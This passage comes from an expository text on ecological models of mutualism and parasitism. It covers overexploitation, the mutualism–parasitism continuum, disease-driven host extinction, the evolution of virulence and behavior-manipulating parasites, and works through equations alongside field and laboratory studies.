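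In a longer experiment, however, the partnership collapsed. The experimenters started eight cultures with the two strains at a one-to-one ratio and diluted each culture 100-fold every five days. Over 25 days, the lysine-requiring strain came to dominate while producing less of the arginine its partner needed. In terms of the model, evolution had lowered β for one of the partners.

In *Low initial metabolite production enhances stability in syntrophic bacterial consortia*, Ye, Dunn and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with ten cultures and a trace of both amino acids in the medium, diluting the cultures every three days. After 27 days, three cultures persisted and seven showed little or no growth. The lysine-requiring founders of the three survivors had initially produced less for their partners than those of the other seven.

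To test whether this difference mattered, they selected pairs of high producers and pairs of low producers, grew them for three days and diluted them 100-fold. Only the low producers returned to their earlier density and kept growing over further transfers. This second test used just three replicates of each kind, but it agrees with the longer experiment.

The equations treat β as fixed and assume that supplying a partner does not harm the supplier. Under those assumptions a larger β always makes a pair safer, which seems to contradict this result. In these bacteria, however, the high producers died off faster, and a mutant that produced neither amino acid could persist among them but declined among the low producers. In a medium rich in both amino acids, high producers also evolved to produce less. A high initial supply therefore did not reliably predict how much each strain would supply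 later.

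## When a mutualist takes more than it gives

When a population loses something by supplying its partner, a partner that becomes too abundant can harm it. The two-species models in the last two sections leave out this possibility. Holland and DeAngelis's 2010 consumer–resource model includes the loss and counts it separately from what the population gains by consuming from its partner.

### Four terms

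In the notation used so far, growth per individual of the first species is

(1/N) dN/dt = r + βM/(h + M) − uM/(e + N) − sN

The terms for the species' own growth, the saturating benefit and self-limitation are unchanged. The new third term is the loss from supplying the partner.

It follows from how much each consumer takes. One unit of M takes uN/(e + N) from the first species, which approaches a maximum of u when N is plentiful and is half of that when N equals e. All of M together takes M times as much, and dividing this among the N suppliers gives uM/(e + N) each. The visits that each plant receives from a population of bees followed the same pattern. (In the original equations β and u are each a product of two numbers, an amount exchanged and a rate at which it turns into growth. Holland and DeAngelis set both conversion rates to 1.)

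When each species consumes something that the other supplies, both equations have a loss term. Plants and mycorrhizal fungi, which trade carbon for phosphorus, are an example. So are corals and the algae that live in them. In many other mutualisms only one species supplies a resource, and the other repays it with a service. A bee drinks nectar and carries pollen, and ants drink the secretions of certain caterpillars and keep parasites away from them. The bee's equation then has no loss term:

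(1/M) dM/dt = r + βN/(h + N) − sM

Providing a service also has drawbacks for the animal, such as the time that ants spend on guard, but Holland and DeAngelis expected these mainly to slow its feeding. Slower feeding lowers the animal's benefit, so the model needs no separate term for the drawbacks.

### How a facultative partner can die out

Their first example is a two-way exchange between identical facultative species, with r = 0.3, β = 0.6, u = 0.2, s = 0.01, and h and e both 0.3. Each species settles at 0.3/0.01 = 30 when alone and at about 70 when the two live together. The table shows how the terms in N's equation change when N is the rarer species.

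| Densities (N, M) | N's gain from M | N's loss to M | Growth per individual of N | Growth per individual of M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 70 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 30 | 0.59 | 0.58 | +0.21 | +0.52 |
| 1, 30 | 0.59 | 4.62 | −3.73 | +0.45 |

N's gain is almost the same in every row, because even 30 partners provide nearly the maximum benefit. But its loss has no upper limit. The loss grows in proportion to M and also as N becomes rarer, since the same consumers then take what they need from fewer suppliers. N falls from a density of 1 to 0.1 in about 0.3 units of time and then dies out, leaving M alone at 30.

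Holland and DeAngelis call this overexploitation. In the earlier models, losing a partner could only return a facultative species to the density it could sustain alone. Here, both species can live alone at a density of 30, but a few individuals of either will die out if they arrive where the other is already established at that density. If enough newcomers arrived, the two species would more than double each other's density.

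The pair that starts with N at 10 and M at 30 also dies out, though both populations grow at first. M grows more than twice as fast as N, and N reaches only about 11 before M takes more than N can replace. N then collapses. With M at 30, N has to start at a density of at least about 14 to survive.

Here the rare species shrinks and the abundant one grows, the reverse of the trends in the previous section's collapse. Adding more of the abundant species would make matters worse. Hale and Valdovinos describe the boundary as a threshold in the ratio of consumers to suppliers.

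With a one-way exchange and the same numbers, the supplier settles at 60 and the consumer at 90. Only the consumer can overexploit its partner, because the consumer provides nothing that the supplier could take. The consumer can also establish itself from any starting density, whereas a sparse supplier still dies out among 30 consumers.

How far these results apply depends on whether losses have an upper limit. Holland and DeAngelis thought it unlikely that growing numbers of fruit-eating animals would ever drive plants to extinction, although their equations predict it. Fruit eaters take fruit and leave the plant standing, so a plant cannot lose more than its whole crop. In the last row of the table, N would grow at 0.88 per individual if it lost nothing to M, so it would recover if its loss could not exceed 0.8.

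Some later pollination models, which Hale and Valdovinos review, therefore track nectar separately from the plants that make it. Overexploitation is more plausible where consumers eat their partner's own tissue or offspring. Holland and DeAngelis give the example of insects that pollinate a plant and whose larvae then eat its seeds.

### What happens to the exploiter

A species that overexploits its partner is worse off in the long run, even if it survives. In the example, M ends at 30 when it could have had 70. If M is obligate, it goes extinct.

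Holland and DeAngelis examined every pairing of facultative and obligate species. The overexploited species died out in all of them, even when it could have lived alone, because its own growth rate of 0.3 was much smaller than the loss of 4.6. A facultative exploiter survived at the density it can sustain alone, while an obligate exploiter died out after the species it exploited.

In these equations, a species can deplete its partner even when it cannot survive without that partner. Suppose both species are obligate, with r = 0 and β = 0.9, values that Holland and DeAngelis also used. The pair can coexist at about 70, as before. But from densities of 1 and 30, N again shrinks at a rate of 3.73, while M grows at a rate of 0.39.

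M keeps growing until N has fallen below about 0.2, because M's growth depends only on how much N there is at that moment. By then N is collapsing. M then declines slowly, because with r at exactly zero only crowding reduces it. M takes nearly 100 units of time to fall to a density of 1, several hundred times as long as N took to lose nine tenths of its population.

Hale and Valdovinos found that the populations can avoid collapse for some parameter values, because the exploiter declines soon enough for its victim to recover. The two populations then settle into a lasting cycle. As in the cycles that Mian and colleagues constructed, a sparse species benefits from an increase in its own numbers, in this case because a larger N spreads the same loss over more suppliers.

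Holland and DeAngelis predicted that overexploitation by obligate consumers would be uncommon, but their equations contain no restraint that would make it so. It may be uncommon because pairs prone to it have already disappeared. If so, its rarity among surviving pairs would be weak evidence that a new pair is safe.

Natural selection does not always supply the restraint either. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* models plants and fungi whose trading strategies evolve. Under one range of strategies, each organism weakened its partner by taking a resource that the partner needed and it did not. Organisms that did more damage had an immediate advantage over those that did less, and both populations quickly evolved to extinction. This happened only within that range, but it shows that selection can favor harming a partner that an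 organism needs.

### Parasitism that lasts

A partner can also become a net burden without destroying its host. Neuhauser and Fargione (2004), in *A mutualism–parasitism continuum model and its application to plant–mycorrhizae interactions*, started from the standard equations for a host and a parasite and let the parasite raise its host's carrying capacity. With the numbers from one of their examples, the equations for a plant (N) and its root fungus (M) are

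(1/N) dN/dt = 2(1 − N/(K + 5M)) − 0.3M

(1/M) dM/dt = 3N − 1 − M

K is the density the plant reaches alone, and it rises with soil fertility. Each unit of fungus supplies nutrients that add 5 to the plant's carrying capacity, but it also draws off carbon, which lowers the plant's growth per individual by 0.3. The plant is facultative and the fungus is obligate.

| Plant alone (K) | Plant with fungus | Fungus | Effect on the plant |
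|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.39 | 6.17 | +139% |
| 2 | 2.39 | 6.18 | +20% |
| 3 | 2.40 | 6.20 | −20% |
| 20 | 2.45 | 6.35 | −88% |

The two organisms are the same in every row. The fungus more than doubles the plant's density on poor soil but cuts it to an eighth on rich soil, and its effect changes from beneficial to harmful at a K of about 2.4. Better soil hardly benefits the plant when the fungus is present, because any increase in plants feeds more fungus, which takes more carbon. With the fungus, the plant's density cannot exceed about 2.56, however fertile the soil.

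Every row is a stable equilibrium, so an obligate exploiter and its host persist together. Two features of the equations explain the difference from overexploitation. First, the loss to each plant is 0.3M however few plants there are, so it does not intensify as plants become rare. Second, the fungus starves quickly without plants. With none left, 6 units of fungus would shrink at a rate of 7 per individual. A rare plant population therefore soon has few fungi to feed and recovers. The fungus's rapid decline when food runs short protects the plant, and its dependence on the plant would not be enough alone. The next section covers how far this holds for true parasites.

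Neuhauser and Fargione make both comparisons described earlier for bees and raspberries. Adding more of the partner to a settled pair reveals parasitism sooner than comparing the host's final densities with and without the partner. At K = 2, the plant is 20 percent denser with the fungus than alone, but adding more fungus would make the plant decline.

The same is true of the example from Holland and DeAngelis. When both species are at a density of 70, each is more than twice as dense as it would be alone, but adding one more unit of either lowers the other's growth, because the benefit has leveled off and the loss has not. Two species can therefore gain a great deal from living together even when each would grow faster in the short term if its partner were slightly less dense.

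Soil fertility can also change which fungus a plant has. Neuhauser and Fargione added a cheater, a second fungus that takes carbon and supplies nothing, and assumed that it grows more slowly than the mutualist but competes strongly with it. In one example, at K = 2, a few cheaters cannot invade a plant and its mutualist, although an abundant population of cheaters can persist. At K = 20, the cheater displaces the mutualist completely. On soil this rich, the cheater harms the plant slightly less than the mutualist does, because it grows more slowly and is less abundant. The plant settles at 2.67 with the cheater, compared with 2.45 with the mutualist alone.

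The prediction about cheaters depends on the assumption about growth rates. If helping the plant makes mutualists grow more slowly than cheaters, fertile soil favors the mutualists instead. Neuhauser and Fargione regarded the true relationship between mutualism and growth rate as an open question. Their model also gives the plant no control over how much carbon it supplies. A plant that could supply less carbon on rich soil might keep the interaction mutualistic.

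### Gradual change and sudden loss

In *Consumer-resource theory predicts dynamic transitions between outcomes of interspecific interactions*, Holland and DeAngelis (2009) found that changing the parameters of simple consumer–resource models could produce every combination of gain, loss and no effect between two coexisting species.

*Transitions of interaction outcomes in a uni-directional consumer-resource system* (2011) divides the possible parameter values for a one-way exchange into four regions: mutualism, commensalism, parasitism and amensalism, in which one species suffers and the other is unaffected. The interaction shifts smoothly between these outcomes as the parameters change continuously. The populations never cycle indefinitely.

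*Uni-directional consumer-resource theory characterizing transitions of interaction outcomes* (Wang, DeAngelis and Holland, 2011) gives a similar map for predators whose prey can also harm them, for instance by eating their eggs. The map's six regions cover predation or parasitism, amensalism and competition. Mutualism is absent because the predator never helps its prey.

Outcomes can change smoothly from one to another, but the interaction can still end abruptly. In the one-way example above, a plant that would reach a density of 30 alone reaches 60 with its pollinator when u, the most that each pollinator can take, is 0.2. As u rises to about 0.226, the plant's density falls to 45, which is still 50 percent higher than it would be alone. Beyond that, the coexistence state disappears and the plant dies out, with no stable stage of parasitism beforehand that might serve as a warning.

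There is such a stage if the greatest benefit to the plant is 0.1 instead of 0.6. The plant gains from the pollinator when u is below about 0.034, persists at less than 30 when u is between 0.034 and 0.045, and dies out when u is higher.

The difference arises because coexistence ends when the plant's density has fallen to about (r + β)/(2s). That is below r/s, the density it can sustain alone, only if β is smaller than r. So in these equations, only a plant that gets most of its growth from its partner can lose everything without its partner first becoming a parasite.

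### Measurements of the shift

In the raspberry fields of Patagonia, the benefit of bee visits levels off as visits become more frequent, but the harm keeps increasing. Sáez, Morales and colleagues (2014), in *Extremely frequent bee visits increase pollen deposition but reduce drupelet set*, counted bees in 16 fields there. Visits ranged from about 4 to about 300 per flower per day. Half came from honeybees and nearly all the rest from an invasive bumblebee.

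Flowers in the busiest fields received about 60 percent more pollen than those in the quietest, roughly 50 grains per stigma instead of 30. More pollen did not increase the number of drupelets, the small segments of the berry, when researchers added it by hand to some of the flowers in six of the fields. In flowers of the busiest fields, the bees had damaged about 80 percent of the styles, the stalks through which pollen reaches the ovules. Their berries had about 30 percent fewer drupelets than those in the quietest fields.

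The number of bees did not depend on the raspberries alone, because growers kept hives and the bumblebees also visited many other plants. In this respect the bees resembled a facultative exploiter, whose numbers stay up no matter how badly its partner does. But the study measured fruit, and growers decide how many raspberry plants there are, so the results are not evidence that bees can reduce a plant population.

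Experimenters have directly varied the density of branchiobdellidans, worms that live on crayfish. In three field experiments, crayfish grew fastest with an intermediate number of worms. With many worms they grew no better than crayfish with none, and in some cases worse. The worms clean the crayfish's gills, but when crowded they appear to eat the gill tissue as well. These experiments, too, measured individual growth, not the crayfish population.

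Creed and Brown (2013), in *Multiple mechanisms of partner regulation may maintain symbiont densities at beneficial levels*, observe that in most mutualisms the smaller partner has more scope to overexploit the larger one than vice versa. As their title suggests, hosts may avoid this by regulating how many symbionts they carry. Holland and DeAngelis's equations leave out this regulation, so they may overstate the danger of overexploitation for hosts that can remove or starve surplus partners.

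Ecologists have long accepted that root fungi can take more from a plant than they give. *Functioning of mycorrhizal associations along the mutualism-parasitism continuum* treats a fungus as parasitic when it does the plant more harm than good overall. The cause can be the plant's stage of development, its environment or possibly the genes of the partners. Neuhauser and Fargione suggested that their model might explain why beneficial fungi decline in heavily fertilized fields.

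More recent studies have questioned whether a single scale from mutualism to parasitism can describe these fungi. *The continuum concept remains a useful framework for studying mycorrhizal functioning* defends the scale, but acknowledges that the carbon a plant gives up and the phosphorus it gains are not enough to predict where a given plant and fungus will fall on it. Neuhauser and Fargione's model is also too narrow in this respect, since it represents the soil by a single number, K.

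The clearest case is still the yeast experiment in which Hoek and colleagues moved a pair from mutualism to parasitism and measured whole populations. Comparable field evidence is scarce, partly because the full model is hard to test. Hale and Valdovinos point out that an ecologist would have to measure up to four response curves, a gain and a loss for each species. They suggest simpler versions in which gains and losses are both proportional to how much the consumer eats, or in which the loss from making nectar is a fixed deduction from the gain. Models with fixed losses behave like those in the previous section and do not predict overexploitation.

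## Whether parasites that need their hosts spare them

In Neuhauser and Fargione's model, the root fungus could not wipe out its plant because it starved as soon as plants became rare. In the simplest models of disease, the parasite also dies out before it can kill off its hosts. Needing a host does not guarantee this, even though a parasite that kills its last host dies too. The outcome depends on how the parasite spreads, and a parasite that dies out first can still do its hosts a great deal of harm.

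### The density at which a parasite dies out

Anderson and May (1979), in *Population biology of infectious diseases*, count viruses, bacteria and protozoa as parasites, along with worms and ticks. Let X be the number of healthy hosts and Y the number of infected ones. Their basic model assumes that new infections are proportional to the product XY, because doubling either group doubles the encounters between them:

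dY/dt = cXY − (m + α + g)Y

Here c is the transmission rate, m is the natural death rate, α is the extra death rate caused by infection, and g is the recovery rate. The number of infected hosts grows only if X is above (m + α + g)/c. Below that density, each infected host infects fewer than one other on average before it dies or recovers, so the parasite dies out while healthy hosts remain. An obligate mutualist with a linear benefit needs a minimum density of partners for the same reason.

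Anderson and May fitted the model to experiments from the 1920s and 1930s in which mice joined colonies infected with the bacterium *Pasteurella muris* at a steady rate. They estimated daily rates of 0.006 for m, 0.06 for α, 0.04 for g and 0.0056 for c, which put the threshold at 0.106/0.0056, or about 19 mice. An infected mouse among 10 healthy ones infects 0.056 mice per day for an average of 9.4 days, or about 0.5 in all, while one among 100 infects about 5.

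By the same estimates, a colony that receives six mice a day settles at about 214 mice, compared with 1,000 without the infection. The model also predicted how the colonies grew over time. However, every colony received at least three times as many mice as it needed to stay above 19, so none tested the threshold. The experimenters also enlarged the living space as numbers rose, to keep density constant, so the model's good fit is weak evidence that crowding speeds transmission.

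If hosts reproduce, a population below the threshold grows until the parasite can spread again. A deadly enough infection then holds the population at a steady level, while a milder one only slows its growth. The equations do not lead to the hosts' extinction in either case.

### How hosts can die out anyway

De Castro and Bolker (2005) reviewed why this result does not hold for some real diseases in *Mechanisms of disease-induced extinction*. One reason is that transmission may not fall as hosts become rare. May and Anderson (1979), in the second part of their article, give the example of sexually transmitted infections. If each host has a fixed number of partners whatever the population size, new infections are proportional to XY/N, where N is the total number of hosts, and there is no threshold density.

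Suppose that hosts have 0.5 births and 0.3 natural deaths per individual per year, that infection adds 1 death per infected individual per year without preventing births, and that an infected host makes 3 contacts a year that would each infect a healthy host. The infected share settles at 75 percent whatever the size of the population. Infection therefore adds an average of 0.75 deaths per individual per year, which changes the growth rate from 0.2 to −0.55. The hosts die out, followed by the parasite. As in overexploitation between mutualists, the harm to each host does not decrease as hosts become rare.

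A contagious facial cancer may threaten Tasmanian devils with extinction. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness* explains that devils spread the cancer by biting, often during mating, so transmission may depend little on population density. However, its authors knew of no parasite restricted to one host species that had driven that species entirely to extinction. *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* (McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan, 2024) reports that devils have since evolved rapidly at genes related to resistance.

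Small populations can die out even when transmission does depend on density. An epidemic continues after healthy hosts fall to the threshold density, because many infected hosts are still spreading the parasite. If the disease is always fatal and no hosts are born during the epidemic, about a fifth of the hosts survive when the population starts at twice the threshold, and about 1 in 22,000 survive when it starts at ten times the threshold. At the higher starting density, a continental population of ten million would have about 450 survivors, but an island population of 10,000 would probably have none.

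Survivors may also be too sparse to recover. Boldin and Kisdi (2016) note that infections with density-dependent transmission can drive hosts extinct if the hosts have an Allee effect. The infection then only has to reduce the population below the density at which the hosts can replace themselves.

### When a second host keeps the parasite going

A second host species that tolerates the infection, called a reservoir, also removes the threshold's protection. Let W be the number of infected hosts of the second species and q the rate at which each infects members of the first. Each healthy member of the first species then becomes infected at rate cY + qW. The term cY falls toward zero as the first species becomes rare, but qW does not.

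If infected hosts die before they can breed, growth per individual in a rare first species is r − qW. With r = 0.2 and qW = 0.3 per year, the species declines at a rate of 0.1 per year until it is extinct. Without the second host, it would recover at a rate of 0.2 per year. The parasite infects and kills members of the first species as before, but although it still needs hosts, it no longer needs that species to survive.

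The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, which infects the skin of amphibians, shows how this can happen. *A Reservoir Species for the Emerging Amphibian Pathogen Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* (Reeder, Pessier and Vredenburg, 2012) followed its spread through a basin of mountain lakes in California. Between 2003 and 2010, yellow-legged frogs disappeared from all but 9 of the 31 lakes and ponds where they had lived, but Pacific chorus frogs remained in all 26 of theirs. In the laboratory, several chorus frogs carried at least 10,000 of the fungus's spores, a load that kills yellow-legged frogs, and nearly all stayed healthy.

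That study did not compare lakes with and without chorus frogs, so it could not establish whether chorus frogs made the losses worse. Scheele, Hunter and colleagues made such a comparison in southeastern Australia in *Reservoir-host amplification of disease impact in an endangered amphibian*. The common eastern froglet has not declined, although they found the fungus on 79 percent of those they sampled in the wild. The endangered northern corroboree frog had vanished or declined by more than 80 percent at all 57 sites under long-term monitoring, and it had declined where froglets were abundant.

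Newly discovered sites generally had denser populations of corroboree frogs, and the researchers found only two infected corroboree frogs at sites without froglets. This fits the model closely, but the newly discovered sites also differed in being within forest instead of open clearings, and nobody knew their earlier populations.

The worldwide toll is disputed. In *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*, Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019) attributed declines in at least 501 amphibian species to chytrid fungi, nearly all to this one. They counted 90 of these species as extinct or presumed extinct in the wild, and another 124 as having lost more than 90 percent of their numbers. About 39 percent of the 501 were still declining, and 12 percent showed signs of recovery.

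Lambert and colleagues (2020) used the published data table to try to reproduce the ratings of how strongly the evidence linked each decline to the disease. Their ratings differed for more than half of the species, and many species rated as having several lines of evidence were left with expert opinion alone. Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2020) replied in *Response to Comment on “Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity”* that the table held only part of their evidence, which also included 454 references and the judgment of specialists. They stood by the figure of 501.

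The criticism makes the total and the list of species less certain, but Lambert and colleagues accept that the disease can devastate amphibians.

Other cases are harder to establish. McCallum and colleagues cite a count that attributes only 31 of 833 plant and animal extinctions to disease, but they think such counts miss many cases because few people look for parasites before a species is gone. Two native rat species on Christmas Island disappeared within about a decade of black rats arriving in 1899. DNA from a blood parasite common in black rats appears in museum specimens of the native rats, but only in those collected after the black rats arrived.

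### How much harm selection favors

Parasites also evolve, and biologists long expected them to become harmless, since a dead host spreads few infections. *Virulence and Pathogen Multiplication* describes how a different view, known as the trade-off hypothesis, replaced this one in the 1980s. In a population of X healthy hosts, one infected host causes this many new infections in total:

R₀ = cX/(m + α + g)

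The hypothesis assumes that a parasite which multiplies faster inside its host does more damage and infects more new hosts per day. If c did not depend on α, the mildest strain would always spread best, because its hosts live longest. In the table's example, m + g is 0.1 per day and an infected host causes 2α/(0.1 + α) new infections per day.

| Extra death rate per day (α) | Infected hosts killed | Average days infectious | New infections per day | New infections in total |
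|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 20% | 8 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 2 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

The strain that kills half its hosts displaces both the milder and the deadlier one. Dependence on living hosts limits the harm in this example, but only to the point where killing hosts any faster would lose the parasite more infections than it gained.

The result depends on transmission leveling off as harm increases. If new infections per day rose in proportion to harm (α), the total per infection would keep rising too, and selection would favor ever deadlier strains. A reservoir can also weaken the limit on harm, because if nearly all transmission comes from a tolerant host, killing members of another species barely reduces the parasite's spread.

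### Myxoma virus in rabbits

The best-known test began in 1950, when Australia released the myxoma virus to control European rabbits. The virus causes only a harmless skin growth in its natural host, a South American rabbit called the tapeti, but this mildness did not carry over to European rabbits. *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain* explains that viral proteins which had evolved to suppress the tapeti's defenses overwhelmed the European rabbit's immune system.

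Researchers tracked the virus by infecting laboratory rabbits with samples from the field:

- **At release in 1950:** the original strain killed an estimated 99.8 percent.
- **Within two years:** strains that killed 90 to 99 percent had become dominant, according to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*. Rabbits infected with them lived longer, so mosquitoes had more time to pick up the virus.
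- **As the virus spread further:** strains that killed 60 to 95 percent came to dominate, according to *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia*.
- **In the 1990s:** samples caused a highly lethal collapse of the immune system, and some killed laboratory rabbits faster than the original strain had.

*Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* explains that very mild strains did not take over because the rabbits' immune systems could control them. A separate release in France led to a similar decline in lethality across Europe.

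The virus probably became highly lethal again because wild rabbits had evolved resistance, which would have favored viruses able to overcome it. The laboratory rabbits had not evolved this resistance, so their death rates measure changes in the virus. Resistant wild rabbits would have died less often from the same strains.

Myxoma is strong evidence against the idea that parasites must become harmless, but it supports the trade-off in the table less directly. *Virus shedding kinetics and unconventional virulence tradeoffs* points out that researchers first explained the myxoma results by recovery. Deadlier strains had less time to spread because rabbits died, and milder ones had less time because rabbits recovered. Evidence that deadlier strains also spread faster per day came later.

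Critics object that few studies have tested whether transmission levels off as harm increases, as most models assume. *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer* notes that if transmission accelerates instead, the most harmful strain does best. *The roles of environmental variation and parasite survival in virulence–transmission relationships* compiled 22 studies of parasites that spread through soil, water or other surroundings and found no common relationship between harm and transmission. There is least reason to expect the theory to hold for these parasites, because they can still infect new hosts after the old one dies.

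A bacterium that causes swollen eyes in birds provides better support. *Experimental evidence for stabilizing selection on virulence in a bacterial pathogen* reports that strains causing intermediate swelling had the highest estimated fitness. But the number of bacteria in a bird had little or no direct effect on how fast the bird infected others, so the usual explanation, faster multiplication, did not account for the result.

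### A stable population of short-lived hosts

Even without a reservoir or any evolution, a host population can persist while its members fare badly. Anderson and May describe a hypothetical human population with a birth rate of 4.5 percent a year and a natural death rate of 1.5 percent. An infection that lasts about four weeks kills roughly 30 percent of those who catch it. The infection can persist only in a population of at least about 380,000 people.

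If people who recover gain no immunity, the infection holds the population just above that number. Only about one person in 200 is infected at any time. But because the population no longer grows, deaths must equal births, so 4.5 percent of people die each year, two-thirds of them from the infection. The parasite's need for hosts keeps it from driving this population to extinction, but the average lifetime still falls from 67 years to 22.

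## Parasites that change their hosts' behavior

The parasites described so far harm their hosts mainly by multiplying in them. Others also change their host's behavior so that the host feeds them, shelters them or takes them to a place where they can reproduce. Biologists call this host manipulation, although many of these parasites have no brain. In *Ecological consequences of manipulative parasites*, Lafferty and Kuris (2012) reserve the term for changes that result from an adaptation of the parasite and, on average, raise its fitness. Such a parasite depends on its host but need not keep it healthy, and some can reproduce only after the host dies.

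### A fungus that makes ants climb

Fungi of the genus *Ophiocordyceps* infect carpenter ants. Beckerson, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *The First of Us*, and a review from the same year, *Insect circadian plasticity as a proposed target*, describe what happens to an infected ant:

1. It stops foraging at regular hours, wanders about day and night, and communicates less with its nestmates.
2. It leaves the nest. This protects the fungus, because healthy ants attack infected ones.
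3. After two to three weeks, it climbs nearby vegetation.
4. Around noon it bites into the plant and never lets go. The bite holds the dead ant in place while the fungus grows out of its body and releases spores into the wind.

Beckerson and colleagues identified the first molecule from the fungus to be linked to a particular change in behavior. It is a small protein fragment, and its gene is about 350 times as active when the fungus is in a climbing ant as when it is grown in culture. The fragment binds to scramblase, a protein in the membranes of nerve cells. Healthy ants injected with the fragment spent more time near citronella oil, which normally repels them. They also touched other ants less often with their antennae and clustered less with nestmates. Ants in which the researchers suppressed scramblase also stayed near the citronella.

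A dulled sense of smell could explain why infected ants lose contact with the colony. It does not yet explain the climb or the bite, since the injected ants showed no detectable change in how they moved. Flies infected with fungi from a different phylum also climb before they die, but they do so around dusk.

The fungus may also depend on ants less than it seems to. *Metabarcoding reveals a hidden endophytic stage of the 'zombie-ant' fungus*, from July 2026, reports that the fungus also lives inside Amazonian mosses, though this doesn't establish whether it could persist there without ants.

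### A fluke that makes fish conspicuous

The fluke *Euhaplorchis californiensis* passes through three hosts in the salt marshes of southern California. Adult worms live in birds and shed eggs in their droppings. Horn snails eat the eggs, and larvae later swim from the snails to killifish, where they form cysts on the brain. The cycle is complete when a bird eats the fish.

Lafferty and Morris (1996), in *Altered Behavior of Parasitized Killifish Increases Susceptibility to Predation*, watched 18 infected and 6 uninfected killifish in an aquarium. In half an hour, the infected fish made an average of 21 conspicuous movements, such as dashing to the surface or turning one side upward, while the uninfected fish averaged 5.3.

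The experimenters then put 95 infected and 53 uninfected fish into each of two pens in a lagoon, and covered one pen with netting to keep birds out. After 20 days, they subtracted the losses in the netted pen from those in the open one. By this estimate, birds had eaten 47 of 91 infected fish and 1 of 50 uninfected fish. The birds had eaten 37 of the 46 fish with more than 1,400 cysts, but only 10 of the 45 with fewer.

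Lafferty and Morris calculated that infection made a fish 31 times as vulnerable to birds. The exact figure rests on very few fish. Four uninfected fish disappeared from the open pen and three from the netted one, so the calculation attributes only one loss to birds. If birds ate all four, the factor is about 10. In either case, each cyst need only raise the risk slightly. Lafferty and Kuris point out that if one cyst multiplied the risk by 1.0025, 1,400 cysts would multiply it about thirtyfold.

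The infected and uninfected fish in the 1996 experiment came from different places, so it could not prove that the fluke caused the difference. Weinersmith, Nadler and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Infections with Euhaplorchis californiensis and a Small Cyathocotylid Increase Conspicuous Behaviors*, raised killifish from eggs and infected some of them once or twice a week for half their lives. Infection increased conspicuous behavior only 1.8-fold across all their measures. The simple count of conspicuous movements rose 1.4-fold, compared with fourfold in 1996.

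Weinersmith and colleagues suspect that the effect is larger in frightened fish, which is plausible but untested. In 1996 observers stood near the tank and netted fish out one at a time, whereas the later study used remote cameras. The later study also did not expose its fish to birds, so the estimates of 10 and 31 still come only from fish that caught the fluke in the wild.

### A protozoan that makes rodents less wary of cats

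*Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite, can infect any warm-blooded animal but reproduces sexually only in cats. Cats shed its egg-like stage in their feces. When rodents or other animals swallow it, the parasite forms cysts in their muscles and brains. If a cat eats an infected animal, the cycle starts again.

Rodents infected with *Toxoplasma gondii* avoid the smell of cats less than healthy ones do. *Health Outcomes Associated with Asymptomatic Toxoplasma gondii Seropositivity in Young Adults*, a 2026 paper that summarizes the experiments, describes this change as reproducible. The claim that cats eat more infected rodents as a result is an inference, because there is no count of rodents eaten comparable to the experimenters' count of prey taken in the killifish pens.

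Other changes are less consistent. *Toxoplasma gondii as a Direct Cause of Reproductive Dysfunction*, a review from 2026, describes a colony of rats in an outdoor enclosure where infected animals explored new things more than uninfected ones but were as successful in mating and social rank. In the mouse experiments that *Beyond Latency* reviews, infected males explored a newly opened part of a maze less than healthy males.

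*Toxoplasma gondii* may change its hosts' behavior through several mechanisms. It carries genes for enzymes similar to one that animals use to make dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, and its cysts in the brain cause chronic inflammation. Testosterone may also matter. Infected rodents made more of it and took greater risks in a task where they could lose a reward, and uninfected rodents given extra testosterone also took greater risks. *The role of parasite-produced dopamine in Toxoplasma gondii-altered host behaviour*, a December 2025 study, still describes the mechanisms in vertebrates as elusive.

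### What manipulation does to predators and prey

To model a parasite that spreads when a predator eats its host, let X and Y be the densities of healthy and infected prey, P the density of predators, and Z the density of the predators that carry the parasite. Each predator catches healthy prey at a rate of a and infected prey at a rate of fa, so f is the factor by which infection raises the risk from predators. Infected predators shed eggs, which infect each healthy prey animal at a rate of vZ. Infected prey do not breed, and they die of other causes at a rate of m:

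dY/dt = vZX − (m + faP)Y

The parasite reaches a predator only if the predator eats the infected animal before something else kills it. The chance of this is

faP/(m + faP)

Suppose that healthy prey have r = 1 and s = 0.01, and that a = 0.01, m = 0.9 and v = 0.005. Predators die at a rate of 0.09 and produce one offspring for every ten prey they eat. Infected predators live and breed normally. Without the parasite, the equilibrium is 90 prey and 10 predators. One infected predator among them would infect five prey in its lifetime.

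| f | Chance that a predator eats an infected prey animal | New infected prey from each one | Prey | Predators | Infected predators | Infected prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 25% | 1.3 | 88 | 10 | 21% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 53% | 2.6 | 76 | 18 | 64% | 2.1% |
| 30 | 77% | 3.8 | 69 | 23 | 70% | 1.0% |

The second and third columns apply when the parasite first arrives, and the others show where the populations settle. The parasite can persist only if f is above 2.25. Increasing f from 1 to 30 raises the chance of transmission less than eightfold, because the chance cannot exceed 100 percent.

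The predator population stays constant when X + fY = 90, where X is the number of healthy prey and Y the number of infected prey, because predators are f times as likely to catch a given infected animal as a given healthy one. At f = 10, about 74 healthy prey and 1.6 infected prey are enough to sustain the predators. Predators can therefore hold the prey at a lower density, where the prey are less crowded, breed faster and support more predators.

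Infected prey are most common at an intermediate f. At higher values, predators remove them almost as soon as they become infected. Long, Leroux and colleagues (2012), in *Interactive effects of nutrient enrichment and the manipulation of intermediate hosts*, report the same pattern from earlier models, in which infection levels off in predators but rises and then falls in prey. If few prey in a field survey are infected, the parasite may therefore be either weak or very effective.

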